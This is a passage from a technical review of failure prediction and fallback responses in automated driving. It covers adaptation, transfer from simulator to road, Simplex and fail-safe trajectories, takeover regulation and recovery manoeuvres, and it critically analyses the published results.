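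The method depends on accurate feedback. Fang and colleagues added errors to UniAD's position and heading, along with motion blur. With typical errors of 1 metre and 2 degrees, the recovery in path error was 57.5%. With 2 metres and 5 degrees it dropped to 3.9%, and with 4 metres and 10 degrees the path was very slightly worse than without adaptation. The check on each update can't reliably catch this problem because it uses the same faulty position.

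Training a planner on accurate feedback can also increase collisions. When Fang and colleagues trained UniAD only to match the car's past movement, with the safeguards on, its paths came closer to the human driver's but its collision rate rose. Training on perception entropy alone reduced collisions but barely improved the paths. With both signals but no check on updates, UniAD collided slightly more often than it did without adaptation. Even the full method made results worse in some scenes.

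Adaptation takes time to help. In the nuScenes tests, recovery was zero over the first five frames of a scene, about 2.5 seconds, and for UniAD it rose from 17% in the next five frames to 27% after frame 25. Adaptation may therefore help in fog that lasts an hour, but it won't help with a sudden burst of spray. The calculations also add a delay. A close variant of Centaur took 313 milliseconds per plan, compared with 244 for the original planner, and a car at 10 metres per second travels 0.7 metres in the extra time. Updating only when the planner was uncertain reduced the time per plan to 280 milliseconds and kept about two-thirds of the improvement in score. Sima and colleagues suggest running the updates on separate hardware to avoid most of the delay.

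An adapted planner is no longer the one that engineers tested, and this risk is the hardest to measure. Fang and colleagues' limit of 0.005 applies to a running average that moves with the updates, by up to 0.001 per frame. Over 100 frames, a value could drift by 0.1, or 20 times the limit. Their nuScenes tests restored the original network after every scene, so they don't show how a car would drive after adapting for an hour. Two cars that started with identical software could also behave differently at the same junction if one had adapted to fog that morning.

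Adapting a planner, like updating its software, can also invalidate a failure predictor's threshold if it was calibrated on the original planner's failures. If adaptation lowers the planner's entropy, an entropy-based alarm may stop going off even though the plan is no safer. Fang and colleagues leave open when a car should start, pause and resume adapting. A more cautious option is to keep the planner unchanged while driving, record the scenes where it was uncertain, and use them to train a new version that engineers can test before release. This doesn't help a car that is in fog now, which still needs a safe response to the alarm.

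## Do predictors still work on other roads, in other weather and outside the simulator?

Adapting the planner or driving the car somewhere new can invalidate a predictor's alarm threshold. Few tests so far have covered new locations. SelfOracle was tested in rain and fog, but only on three tracks it had already been trained on, and Kuhn's BMW recordings all come from the Munich area.

### Four kinds of transfer

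In new conditions, the predictor's inputs may look different and the policy may make different errors. The same predictor score may also correspond to a different chance of failure, such as 1% instead of 10%.

| Transfer | Inputs | Policy's errors | Link between score and errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| New route | Different buildings, markings and junctions | New errors where the layout is new | A cue such as low speed may no longer go with failure |
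| New weather or light | The whole image changes | Anything from no change to constant failure | A very unusual image may be harmless |
| Another vehicle or software version | A new camera position, or almost no change after an update | Can change completely | Old failures may no longer show where the policy is weak |
| Simulator to physical car | Real noise, blur and lighting | Some errors disappear and others appear | The same score may go with a different risk |

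Engineers can measure a change in the inputs immediately from unlabeled recordings, but to measure a change in how the inputs relate to failures, they need examples of failures from the new conditions, which take much longer to collect.

Predictors can work better in some traffic situations than in others, even within one simulator. For each of their scenarios, Naziri and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict which close encounters would turn into failures after small changes, using only the minimum time to collision, the distance and the relative speed. The classifiers found 31% of the failure-prone encounters in one scenario and 64% to 86% in the others. Because each classifier was tailored to its own scenario, it could well do worse in a new one.

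### What a data split tests

Researchers usually estimate transfer by training on part of their data and testing on the rest. The estimate depends heavily on how they split the data.

Ten seconds of driving, recorded ten times a second, contains 71 different 3-second windows. Each window shares 29 of its 30 measurements with the next. If a researcher shuffles the windows and trains on 80% of them, a typical test window has a 96% chance of having at least one immediate neighbour in the training data (1 − 0.2²). The neighbour nearly always has the same label. A network can therefore score well on the test by memorising the recordings.

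Splitting by recording removes these neighbours but leaves other overlaps.

| Split by | What the predictor can no longer reuse | What may still overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Neighbouring windows | Roads, drivers and cars |
| Route | Landmarks and familiar junctions | Drivers, cars and local road design |
| Driver | One person's habits | Roads and cars |
| Vehicle model | One car's camera position and controls | Roads and software |
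| City | Local layouts, markings and driving customs | Software and perhaps cars |

Driver overlap between training and test data matters a lot in the ADAS-TO takeover dataset because ten of the 327 drivers supplied 40.4% of the clips. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping each driver's clips on one side of the train-test split, and the clips can also be split by car brand or model. As expected, BATON's detection scores were highest on later trips by known drivers, lower on new drivers and lowest on new car models.

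Even a strict split can provide very little evidence about how a predictor will perform in a new place. If a researcher trains a predictor in four cities and tests it in a fifth, 10,000 test windows give a precise result for the fifth city but only one example of moving to a new city. The next city could be much harder. No split of the BMW data could test how well a predictor works in a new city.

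### Why an update can make recorded failures obsolete

A recorded failure is specific to the policy and the situation in which it occurred. Hecker and colleagues define their score as the difficulty of a scene for a given driving model. After an update, a policy may handle a road differently even though the road looks the same to the camera.

Suppose a fleet has recorded 100 failures, 60 on sharp bends and 40 at junctions. An update stops the failures on bends and leaves those at junctions unchanged, but it makes the car brake too late when other vehicles cut in, which causes 30 new failures over the same distance. If the predictor catches 86% of the kinds of failure it was trained on and none of the new kind, it now catches about 34 of 70, or 49%. It also keeps raising alarms on bends, where every alarm is now false. A check for unfamiliar images wouldn't detect the problem, because none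 of the scenes is new.

White-box predictors also need retraining, because an update can change what the network's internal values represent.

The amount of old data that engineers can reuse depends on how they defined failure. With Hecker and colleagues' definition, they can relabel the old recordings by running the new network on them and comparing its steering with the human driver's. They can't relabel disengagements this way, because the safety driver reacted to what the old software did, and nobody knows whether the driver would have had to take over from the new software.

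Public takeover data mix many software versions. The ADAS-TO recordings run from December 2019 to February 2026 and include several generations of openpilot, which gained end-to-end speed control in one release and a planner based on a learned world model in a later one. The dataset records the version for each route, so researchers could train predictors on older versions and test them on newer ones. This test would be useful for the clips in which openpilot was in control, but in 63.3% of the original recordings only the carmaker's own system was active.

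A predictor that receives the policy's planned actions is more likely to keep working after the policy is updated, because its input changes when the plan does. *ReAP* (2026), a failure monitor for robot manipulation, takes this approach. It kept some of its ability to predict failures when it was trained on one policy's runs and tested on another's without adaptation. But it did only modestly better than the best rival methods on unseen tasks, and a robot arm in a fixed workspace is a much simpler case than a car in traffic.

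### Retraining the predictor as conditions drift

Instead of keeping the predictor fixed, Stocco and Tonella update it with images from the car's own driving. They start from SelfOracle's autoencoder, which raises an alarm when it can't rebuild the camera image well. Many such alarms are false because the driving network copes with the scene. The method uses those cases as training data:

1. The autoencoder scores each image as before.
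2. The system also measures the driving network's dropout uncertainty or the car's distance from the centre of its lane.
3. If the image's error is above the alarm threshold but the driving network is confident, or the car is well placed, the system stores the image as a likely false alarm.
4. The autoencoder then retrains, giving more weight to the images it rebuilt badly.

The retraining minimises a weighted sum of the reconstruction errors:

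L = Σ wᵢ × error( xᵢ )

Here xᵢ is an image and wᵢ is its weight, which comes from the image's reconstruction error before retraining. Instead of weighting images, an earlier version of the method copied the likely false alarms several times and discarded some of the ordinary images. Neither version requires human labels, because an autoencoder's target is the image itself. To retrain the driving network, by contrast, engineers would need the right steering angle for every image.

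Stocco and Tonella tested the method with DAVE-2 on the three Udacity tracks. They counted likely false alarms in sunshine, then measured how many failures in rain the predictor caught 3 seconds ahead. The table shows averages over the tracks before and after weighted retraining, with dropout uncertainty as the measure of confidence.

| Size of the compressed image | Likely false alarms per track | Failures caught | Precision |
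|---|---|---|---|
| 2 numbers | 156 → 63 | 66% → 67% | 60% → 73% |
| 16 numbers | 149 → 11 | 73% → 91% | 70% → 90% |

After retraining, the larger autoencoder raised fewer false alarms, and its average miss rate across the three tracks fell from 27% to 9%. The version with only two numbers, as in SelfOracle, also raised fewer false alarms but missed about as many failures as before. The larger autoencoder caught every failure on the Lake track both before and after retraining, so the drop in its miss rate came entirely from the other two tracks.

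These results don't show that the predictor can adapt to a change in the weather. All the retraining images came from sunny laps, and rain appeared only in the failure test. The autoencoder was first trained on a single lap of each track, so the extra images probably filled gaps in its sunny training data, such as views from sharp bends. To test whether it can adapt to drift, researchers could retrain it during, for example, a month of light rain that the car handles well, then check that harmless rain no longer raises alarms and that dangerous rain still does.

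It's also unclear how much the weighting contributes. The earlier copying method achieved almost the same result as weighting, reducing the larger autoencoder's false alarms from 149 to 14 and raising the share of failures caught to 90%. Both methods gave the autoencoder up to 50 more passes through the data. Comparing them with an autoencoder that simply trained for longer would show whether the choice of images matters much.

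The false-alarm counts use the threshold set before retraining. In normal use, the method sets a new threshold after retraining to match the chosen false-alarm rate. If engineers choose 5% again, about 5% of normal images will again exceed the threshold, so retraining will help only if the method catches more failures.

Retraining can also make a predictor perform worse on images it used to handle well. The larger autoencoder's error on images it had rebuilt well before retraining changed by an average of 32 units, about a tenth of its alarm threshold. The change was 38 units with the copying method.

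A greater danger is that the method treats the driving network's confidence as evidence that a scene is safe. If the network is confidently wrong, its mistakes become training examples of normal driving, and the predictor learns not to raise an alarm in those scenes. Stocco and Tonella acknowledge this risk and report that it didn't arise in their tests. Checking lane position instead avoids this problem, but a car can be centred in its lane while heading for a stationary lorry.

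### The same test in a simulator and on a small car

Few experiments measure a failure signal both in simulation and on a physical vehicle. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) did so in *Mind the Gap!*, using a one-sixteenth-scale radio-controlled car called the Donkey Car and a matching simulation. The car drove on an 11-metre indoor track at up to 5 km/h, without traffic. They trained three network designs separately on the physical and simulated tracks, and all six trained networks completed 50 laps without leaving the road.

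The researchers then altered the camera images while the networks drove, with 19 kinds of noise, blur, weather, lighting change or loss of resolution, each at five strengths. They gave each lap a severity score based on whether the car left the track, whether it recovered, and how early it went wrong. The physical and simulated cars had the same severity in 58% of the 285 pairs of laps, the physical car did worse in 27%, and the simulated car did worse in 15%.

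The gap between simulated and physical laps depended strongly on the type of alteration. Artificial weather caused failures in 56 of 60 simulated laps and 53 of 60 physical ones. Changes in brightness, contrast or saturation caused failures in 27 of 45 simulated laps but 38 of 45 physical ones. A predictor trained on the simulated failures would therefore have had too few examples of failures caused by lighting.

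The failure signal was the driving network's dropout uncertainty. In normal driving, it was higher on the physical car than in the simulator for all three designs, though the difference was negligible for DAVE-2, small for Chauffeur and large for Epoch. The networks still drove the physical car without failing, so a threshold set in the simulator could produce extra false alarms on the real car. The distributions of steering angles in the simulator and on the physical car were statistically indistinguishable. A black-box monitor that checked only steering would therefore have found no difference between the two, even though the cars took measurably different paths.

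The uncertainty estimates in the two environments came from separately trained networks, so the gap could partly come from differences in training.

Uncertainty measured in the simulator helped predict which tests the physical car would fail. Stocco and colleagues took 86 tests that the simulated car had passed and flagged those with uncertainty above the median for all the simulated runs. The physical car failed 25 of the 86 tests, and 21 of these failures (84%) had been flagged. Of the 61 tests that the physical car passed, 21 had also been flagged, a false-alarm rate of 34%. The paper reports 5% missed failures, which is the four misses divided by all 86 tests, but they make up 16% of the 25 failures.

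The ranking carried over better than the absolute level, at least for DAVE-2, which supplied 16 of the 25 failures. This is encouraging for developing a predictor in simulation and then resetting its threshold on a real vehicle. But the test ranked whole laps and gave no lead times, so it can't show whether the uncertainty rose before the car left the track.

### Failures that only one environment produces

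Later work on the reality gap, the difference between simulated and real driving, mostly evaluates driving policies rather than failure predictors. But it also shows how reliable simulated failures are as labels for training predictors.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared four ways of testing a small indoor car: pure simulation, driving the physical car on fully simulated sensor data, driving it on real sensor data with virtual objects added, and real driving. It tested two driving policies, an end-to-end network that used a camera and a modular stack that used lidar, a laser distance sensor. The table gives the number of failed runs for the three combinations of test and policy where the results differed most.

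| Test and policy | Simulation | Physical car, simulated sensors | Physical car, virtual objects added | Real driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles near bends, end-to-end | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles near bends, modular | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room, end-to-end | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The simulator produced failures that the real cars did not have and missed some that they did. A predictor trained on the simulated runs near bends would have learned from five failures that the real end-to-end car never had, and would have had no examples of the modular car's real failures. The end-to-end network had learned from real images, so the simulated images were unfamiliar to it.

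The modular car failed because of perception errors. When the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles, the car completed all eight real runs. A simulator that makes detection too easy can therefore hide the errors that matter most for training a predictor. Adding virtual objects to real sensor data produced the same number of failures as the real runs in all three combinations, but each number comes from only three to eight runs.

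Test results also differ between simulators. In an example from *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025), a lane-keeping policy stays in its lane in Udacity but leaves it on the same 70-metre road in Donkey and BeamNG. When the researchers searched for failures with one simulator, only 47% of the failures recurred in all three. Searching with two simulators and favouring roads on which their results agreed raised this to 70%.

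This is a reason for caution about predictors tested only in Udacity, such as SelfOracle and ThirdEye. The 47% doesn't apply to them directly, because the search looked for difficult roads, where small differences between simulators can decide the result. Training on failures that recur across simulators should remove some labels that reflect one simulator's quirks. But Sorokin and colleagues assume without testing that a failure in all three simulators is a real defect. All three could leave out the same thing, such as glare on a wet road.

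Evidence on the gap between simulation and real driving is often narrow. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, surveyed 235 studies and found that only 61 used measures from more than one of four groups: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Making simulated images look more realistic doesn't establish that tests that fail in simulation will also fail on the road. Results from scaled cars don't automatically carry over to full-size ones either, according to the survey. Scaled cars moving at walking pace carry no passengers, have very little momentum and, in most of these tests, encounter no traffic.

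For a failure predictor to carry over from a simulator to the real world, the failures have to match and the predictor's score has to rise before them in both environments. The rise also has to be similar in size if engineers want to keep the same threshold. *Mind the Gap!* comes closest to testing this, but it used only one track. Gerstenecker and colleagues, who tested driving policies in CARLA, regard good results there as necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads.

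### From accident videos to drivers' takeovers

*Observe Before You Alert* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2026) presents VLAlert, a predictor trained on real dashcam footage instead of simulated driving. The 6,406 training clips come from four collections of accidents, near-collisions and other traffic anomalies, along with uneventful driving. VLAlert predicts danger on the road without receiving the driving policy's plan, so a software update doesn't change its inputs. However, VLAlert also can't directly detect whether the policy is about to respond correctly.

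Once a second, a vision-language model examines eight video frames and describes any hazards. Smaller networks then use its internal values to choose whether to stay silent, observe or alert. Observing delays the warning and changes which frames the model receives next, so it can gather more evidence about an uncertain scene.

The transfer test used the 221 ADAS-TO clips that remained after two of the researchers reviewed the dataset's 285 critical clips and removed takeovers that weren't mainly about safety. VLAlert kept the settings chosen on the accident data. In the last five seconds before the takeover, it alerted in 196 clips (88.7%), compared with 164 (74.2%) for a rival called Open-BADAS. In the clips where each system alerted during that period, its first alert came an average of 3.9 seconds before the takeover for VLAlert and 3.5 seconds for Open-BADAS.

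This test changes the task from predicting accidents to predicting drivers' interventions, and keeping the settings fixed makes it stricter. But every clip contains a takeover, so a system that alerted constantly would score 100%. VLAlert's lead over Open-BADAS could therefore come from better recognition of danger or from alerting more often. The clips also can't provide a false-alarm rate or a meaningful precision. Wang and colleagues make this point about another of their tests, which used 2,211 simulated crashes filmed from the roadside, and it applies here too. Their paper still reports an F1 score of 0.686 for VLAlert on the takeover clips. F1 combines precision with the share of events caught, and with no negative clips it should have been about 0.97.

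The accident data do include uneventful driving, and there the advantage is smaller. VLAlert had an AUROC of 0.689, against 0.610 for Open-BADAS, and a precision of 18.8%, against 18.4%. VLAlert's precision, F1 score and balanced accuracy together imply that it raised an alarm in roughly 40% of the seconds when none was needed. A random alarm that was on in 40% of seconds would go off at least once in 92% of five-second periods. VLAlert warns the driver only after two alerts in a row, which the random alarm would produce in about 43% of such periods. So the 88.7% is probably better than chance, but how much better depends on how often VLAlert would alert in harmless traffic.

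That question is more pressing because all 221 clips came from cases where the car was close to the vehicle ahead or closing on it fast. VLAlert may have recognised danger, or it may have reacted to a large vehicle in front, which is common in traffic jams. Running it with the same settings on whole drives, such as BATON's, would give the missing number of false alarms per hour.

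## What should the vehicle do after an alarm?

VLAlert's warnings came an average of almost four seconds before the driver took over. Whether four seconds is enough depends on the car's speed and on who has to respond.

### Matching the response to the warning time

A car that brakes at 3 metres per second squared takes about 4.6 seconds and 32 metres to stop from 50 km/h. From 130 km/h it takes about 12 seconds and 217 metres. The alarm doesn't have to come quite that early, because lead time assumes that the car keeps its present speed, and a braking car covers only half as much ground in the same time. To stop just short of the place where the failure would happen, it needs

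lead time ≥ delay + v / 2a

where v is the speed and a is the deceleration. With a delay of half a second, this gives 2.8 seconds at 50 km/h and 6.5 seconds at 130 km/h. The table applies the same formula to other responses. It uses the average takeover time of 2.7 seconds from Zhang and colleagues' review for the driver, and assumes that a lane change takes 5 seconds.

| Response | Warning needed at 50 km/h | Warning needed at 130 km/h | Main drawback |
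|---|---|---|---|
| The car brakes hard in its lane (8 m/s²) | 1.4 s | 2.8 s | The vehicle behind may hit it |
| The car brakes moderately in its lane (3 m/s²) | 2.8 s | 6.5 s | It ends up stationary in traffic |
| The driver takes over and brakes (3 m/s²) | 5.0 s | 8.7 s | Many drivers take far longer than average |
| The car changes lane, then brakes (3 m/s²) | 7.8 s | 11.5 s | It needs a free lane and working perception |
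| The car asks the driver, waits 10 s, then brakes (4 m/s²) | 11.7 s | 14.5 s | Most predicted failures would come first |

Many of the simulator tests gave 3 seconds of warning. In town, that is just enough time for the car to brake moderately by itself. On a motorway, the car's only option is to brake hard, which is dangerous if the alarm is false.

Slowing down a little is the natural response to a doubtful alarm. Dropping from 50 to 40 km/h takes about 2 seconds at a gentle 1.5 metres per second squared and shortens the later braking distance from 32 to 21 metres. A false alarm then delays the passengers by only a few seconds, so engineers can set a low threshold for slowing down and a much higher one for stopping. RiskMonitor went straight to braking, but Xiong and colleagues tested it in scenes where that was usually right.

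Asking a remote operator for help works best once the car is slow or stationary, because the operator has to understand the scene from video before giving useful advice. At 50 km/h, the car travels 14 metres every second while the operator is working this out.

### The Simplex architecture

Seto, Krogh and colleagues described the Simplex architecture in 1998 as a way to upgrade control software safely while it runs. It has three parts:

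- The **untrusted controller** performs well, but engineers can't prove that it is safe. In an automated car, this is the driving policy.
- The **trusted controller** is simpler and more cautious, and engineers have verified it. It serves as the fallback controller.
- The **switching rule** decides at each moment which of the two is in charge.

The switching rule depends on the recoverable region, the set of situations from which the trusted controller can still keep the car safe. The untrusted controller operates without restriction inside this region. The trusted controller takes over when the next action could take the car outside it.

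Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h towards a stationary lorry, and the trusted controller can brake at 3 metres per second squared. The rule runs ten times a second, and the policy might accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared between checks. In the next tenth of a second the car could travel 1.4 metres and reach 14.1 metres per second, from which it needs 33.1 metres to stop. The rule must therefore switch to the trusted controller when the lorry is still 34.5 metres away.

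A rule that switched to the trusted controller when the collision was 2 seconds away would do so 27.8 metres from the lorry. The controller would then work as its designers verified but still hit the lorry at about 18 km/h, because it took over too late.

Simplex needs no estimate of how likely the policy is to fail, so it avoids the false alarms that such estimates cause. A failure predictor can still be useful alongside it, because an early alarm lets the car brake gently, whereas the switching rule would brake at the last moment. But the rule relies on the measured distance to the lorry, so if perception misses the lorry, the car appears to be well inside the recoverable region until the impact.

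### Fail-safe trajectories

In traffic, the recoverable region changes constantly because other road users move. Engineers can't compute it in advance for every scene, but the car can check each new plan as it drives. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, set out such a check, and Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, tested one in urban traffic. The general method works like this:

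1. The planner proposes a path.
2. The verifier works out every place that other road users could reach, not just where they will probably go.
3. It looks for a fail-safe trajectory, which branches off the proposed path and brings the car to a safe state, such as a standstill, without entering any of those places.
4. If one exists, the car follows the first part of the proposed path and stores the fail-safe trajectory.
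5. If none exists, the car follows the fail-safe trajectory it stored last time.

The argument for safety is by induction. The car starts with a safe way out and takes a step only if it will still have one afterwards.

The braking rate planned for a fail-safe stop affects how the car drives all the time. If the car follows another at 50 km/h and must allow for the one ahead braking at 8 metres per second squared, then with a half-second delay it needs a gap of about 7 metres to stop safely by also braking at 8. Braking at 4 requires 19 metres, and braking at 3 requires 27. A gentler stop also takes longer, so the verifier has to look further ahead, and the areas that other road users could reach grow. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses 4 metres per second squared as a compromise between an uncomfortable stop and overcautious driving.

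Pek, Manzinger and colleagues tested their verifier on critical urban scenarios recorded in real traffic. The simulated car followed only safe trajectories, even when its planner had no information about other road users. This was a demanding test of the verifier, because such a planner would often have hit someone. Matthias Althoff, one of the researchers, told TUM's news service (2020) that the verifier did not make the car drive any worse.

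The guarantee covers what Pek, Manzinger and colleagues call legal safety, which means the car never causes an accident as long as others obey the traffic rules. It doesn't cover accidents caused by a driver who runs a red light. The verifier can also only account for road users that are detected or anticipated, so a lorry that perception misses is as much of a problem here as in Simplex.

Newer systems apply the same safeguard to less predictable planners. *SanDRA* (2025) computes fail-safe solutions in parallel with a language model that chooses manoeuvres. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), each component that can propose a manoeuvre must also supply a fail-safe trajectory that avoids collisions under worst-case assumptions.

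### Planning for the loss of perception

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* addresses perception failures. Model predictive control (MPC) plans several steps ahead, carries out the first, and plans again. The fallback-safe version makes two plans at every step. The normal plan uses the neural network's interpretation of the camera image. The fallback plan uses only measurements that stay accurate if the network fails, and it must end in a recovery set, a set of states where the vehicle can stay safe without the camera.

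The key constraint is that both plans begin with the same action:

first action of normal plan = first action of fallback plan

The vehicle's current action is therefore also the first step of a safe fallback plan. If an alarm comes at the next step, the rest of that plan is still valid.

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone first tried this on a simulated drone that loses its position when its vision fails. In one test, the drone had to cross a road, where an emergency landing would be dangerous. It slowed down beside the road, kept a landing place available on the near side, and crossed only once it had a plan to land on the far side. A drone that looked for a landing place only after the failure came down on the road. Cars have the same problem at level crossings and busy junctions, where stopping halfway may be worse than carrying on. The drone tests assumed a perfect alarm, so they show the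 value of planning ahead but not how well any particular monitor works.

The second test used a real monitor on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. The researchers trained the aircraft's vision network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then added rain, snow and darkness to the simulation. The monitor scored images by their reconstruction error, as SelfOracle does, and the fallback braked the aircraft to a stop. After calibration on 100 runs, the monitor had almost no false alarms at a permitted miss rate of 5%. At a permitted miss rate of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway, and more than 80% of the runs the fallback interrupted would otherwise have failed.

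That ratio of useful to needless stops is much better than most driving predictors would achieve, but severe weather was common in the test and the calibration runs came from the same mix of conditions. An aircraft alone on a runway can also stop almost anywhere, unlike a car in the middle lane of a motorway.

### Takeover requests and minimal-risk manoeuvres

Under SAE's J3016, a level 3 system must keep driving for at least several seconds after it asks the person in the driving seat to take over. A level 4 system must reach a minimal-risk condition by itself. J3016 defines this condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. But J3016 is a classification and sets no minimum warning time or braking rate.

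UN Regulation 157 sets timing and braking limits for automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads at up to 130 km/h. When the system reaches its limits, it issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand, and makes it more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car may begin a minimal-risk manoeuvre once at least 10 seconds have passed since the request. It then slows down with its hazard lights on, aiming to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

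At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres during those 10 seconds and another 163 metres while it brakes. The sequence suits events that the car can anticipate from a map, such as the end of the motorway. It is too slow for the failures that most predictors warn of, since even Kuhn's BMW predictor was tested only up to seven seconds ahead. Under the regulation, a severe fault in the car or the system can start the minimal-risk manoeuvre immediately, and an imminent collision triggers an emergency manoeuvre, which may brake harder.

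An alarm that warns only that the policy will probably fail within 3 seconds doesn't fit either exception neatly, because the equipment may be working properly and there may be no sign of a collision yet. Manufacturers would have to decide whether to treat such an alarm as an emergency, which would mean emergency responses to false alarms too, or to use it only to slow the vehicle while the system stays engaged.

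The UN has also been preparing global rules for automated driving systems in general. Its working party on automated vehicles approved a draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote in June. The draft relies less on fixed numbers than Regulation 157 does. It requires manufacturers to make a documented case that their system is safe and to monitor it in service, so the quality of a car's failure detection would be part of the evidence.

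### When the fallback does harm

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over, a manoeuvre meant to clear the road after a minor collision, and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month.

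The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and lost track of the pedestrian. Pulling over was a reasonable fallback for a side impact, but the software chose between stopping and pulling over using the same perception that had just failed. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a collision.

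There is a strong argument for the vehicle staying still after any contact with a person until someone has checked the scene. But stopping in the lane isn't always safer. A stationary car on a motorway can cause a high-speed crash, and one in a narrow street can block an ambulance.

Obstruction gets worse when many cars stop for the same reason. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo robotaxis encountered thousands of dark traffic lights. The cars could treat these as four-way stops, but some asked remote staff for confirmation first. According to Waymo, the requests came faster than staff could answer, and the delays added to congestion.

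If ten operators each need 20 seconds per request, they can answer 30 requests a minute. If 60 arrive each minute, 300 cars will be waiting after ten minutes, and the last will wait another ten. A fallback that works well for one car can fail for a fleet because the cars' alarms aren't independent.

Moon (2026), in *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders*, notes that California already requires companies to report immobilised driverless cars and will also penalise them if their vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes. The rule does little about shorter blockages, which can still be serious in a fire, but it gives companies a reason to consider the cost of needless stops when they choose an alarm threshold.

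### Recovering as well as stopping

*AutoAgent0* (2026) tries to get the car moving again after rejecting a plan. A separate perception system, which adds lidar and checks for missed or false detections, builds its own picture of the scene. Fixed rules then score each plan for collisions, leaving the road, time to collision and progress. If every plan from the driving policy fails, a vision-language model chooses from 15 manoeuvres, such as waiting, creeping forward, reversing or passing an obstacle on the left. Ordinary software turns the choice into a path, and the same rules check it before the car moves. If the path fails, the model receives the reason and chooses again.

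The researchers tested it on Fail2Drive, a simulator benchmark by Gerstenecker and colleagues that has standard and altered routes. The table shows what each part added to the SparseDriveV2 planner.

| Version | Successful routes | Collisions per route | Fallbacks or recoveries per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 63.4% | 0.445 | – |
| With rules that reject bad plans and brake | 60.0% | 0.095 | – |
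| With better perception as well | 74.0% | 0.050 | 54.2 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 | 20.3 |

Rejecting bad plans cut collisions by almost four-fifths but slightly lowered the success rate, because the car often stopped and then had no acceptable way to continue. Recovery manoeuvres got it moving again after many of these stops but nearly tripled the collisions compared with braking alone. The choice of manoeuvre also mattered, since picking one at random succeeded on 73.0% of routes, slightly fewer than braking alone, and led to four times as many collisions.

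The gains were largest for weak planners. UniAD's success rate rose from 32.0% to 69.0%, while BridgeDrive, which already used lidar, rose from 85.0% to 90.3%. Some of the improvement for camera-only planners therefore probably comes from the extra sensor and detectors. When the system had perfect information about the scene, SparseDriveV2 reached 90.3%, so perception errors caused many of the remaining failures.

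The recovery step is much too slow for an emergency. In a separate timing test, Claude Opus 5, the model used in the main experiments, typically took 4.7 seconds to choose a manoeuvre. The simulator paused during this time, but a real car at 50 km/h would have travelled 65 metres. The results are better evidence for having the car brake first and consult the model once it has stopped, when the delay matters much less.

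Some recoveries also failed because the model misread the scene. When a vehicle blocked the way ahead, a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, tried creeping forward, swerving left and creeping again. It misjudged how the other vehicle was moving and which side was free, and the run ended with a collision and a timeout. On the same route, GPT-6 Astra also misjudged the vehicle's motion at first, but it braked and waited, which gave it time to correct the mistake and pass on the right.

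*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* checks for commands that are safe in themselves but make the trip impossible to complete, such as skipping a required checkpoint. In 108 simulated runs with faulty commands, a Simplex-style monitor that checked only driving safety succeeded 44% of the time, no better than no monitor. The mission-level monitor raised this to 73%. Its fallback slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

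In Tsai and Hariri's tests, all 30 failed runs came after the fallback had activated at least once, which they take as a sign that recovery is a bigger weakness than detection. But the fallback activated about five times per run on average, so it had probably activated in most of the successful runs too, which makes the figure less conclusive. Stronger evidence is that 24 of the 30 failures involved a breach of driving safety and 21 happened in dense traffic, where slowing down in lane may not be enough. In nine of the failures, the monitor detected the mission problem late or not at all.

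### Switching back and forth

After a fallback controller takes over, the car has to decide when to return control to the policy. If the same threshold triggers both the takeover and the return, a score that hovers around it makes the car brake, release and brake again, which is uncomfortable and confuses the drivers behind. Switching can also create dangers that neither controller would cause alone. For example, if the policy would cross a junction and the fallback would stop before it, switching between them can leave the car in the middle.

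One common remedy is to use two thresholds, so that the fallback starts, for example, when the score rises above 0.6 and ends only when it falls below 0.4. Another is to set a minimum time in fallback. Argus requires 20 flag-free frames, but these last only about a second in its simulator. *Fallback-Safe MPC* avoids the problem by never switching back, which suits an aircraft that has stopped on a runway but would strand a car after every false alarm.

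A longer minimum time in fallback gives steadier driving but makes each false alarm more disruptive. A predictor with 54 false alarms an hour and a 10-second minimum would keep the car in fallback for up to nine minutes of every hour. *AutoAgent0* still triggered a recovery about once every 49 metres. Its routes are full of deliberate hazards, but a passenger would hardly accept anything near that rate.

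Waiting for several alarms before the first switch is also risky. In one *AutoAgent0* comparison, a monitor based on the planner's uncertainty could act only after three warnings in a row. It never produced three in a row, and the car hit a pedestrian.

### Drivers who stop responding

When the alarm goes to a person, each false alarm also makes them less likely to respond to the next, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In laboratory experiments, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that most people matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, so they responded to about half of the alarms if about half were true. Drivers may respond more often than laboratory volunteers because missing a warning on the road can kill them. But a predictor whose alarms are right 1.6% of the time, like the once-an-hour example earlier, would still give them little reason to keep responding.

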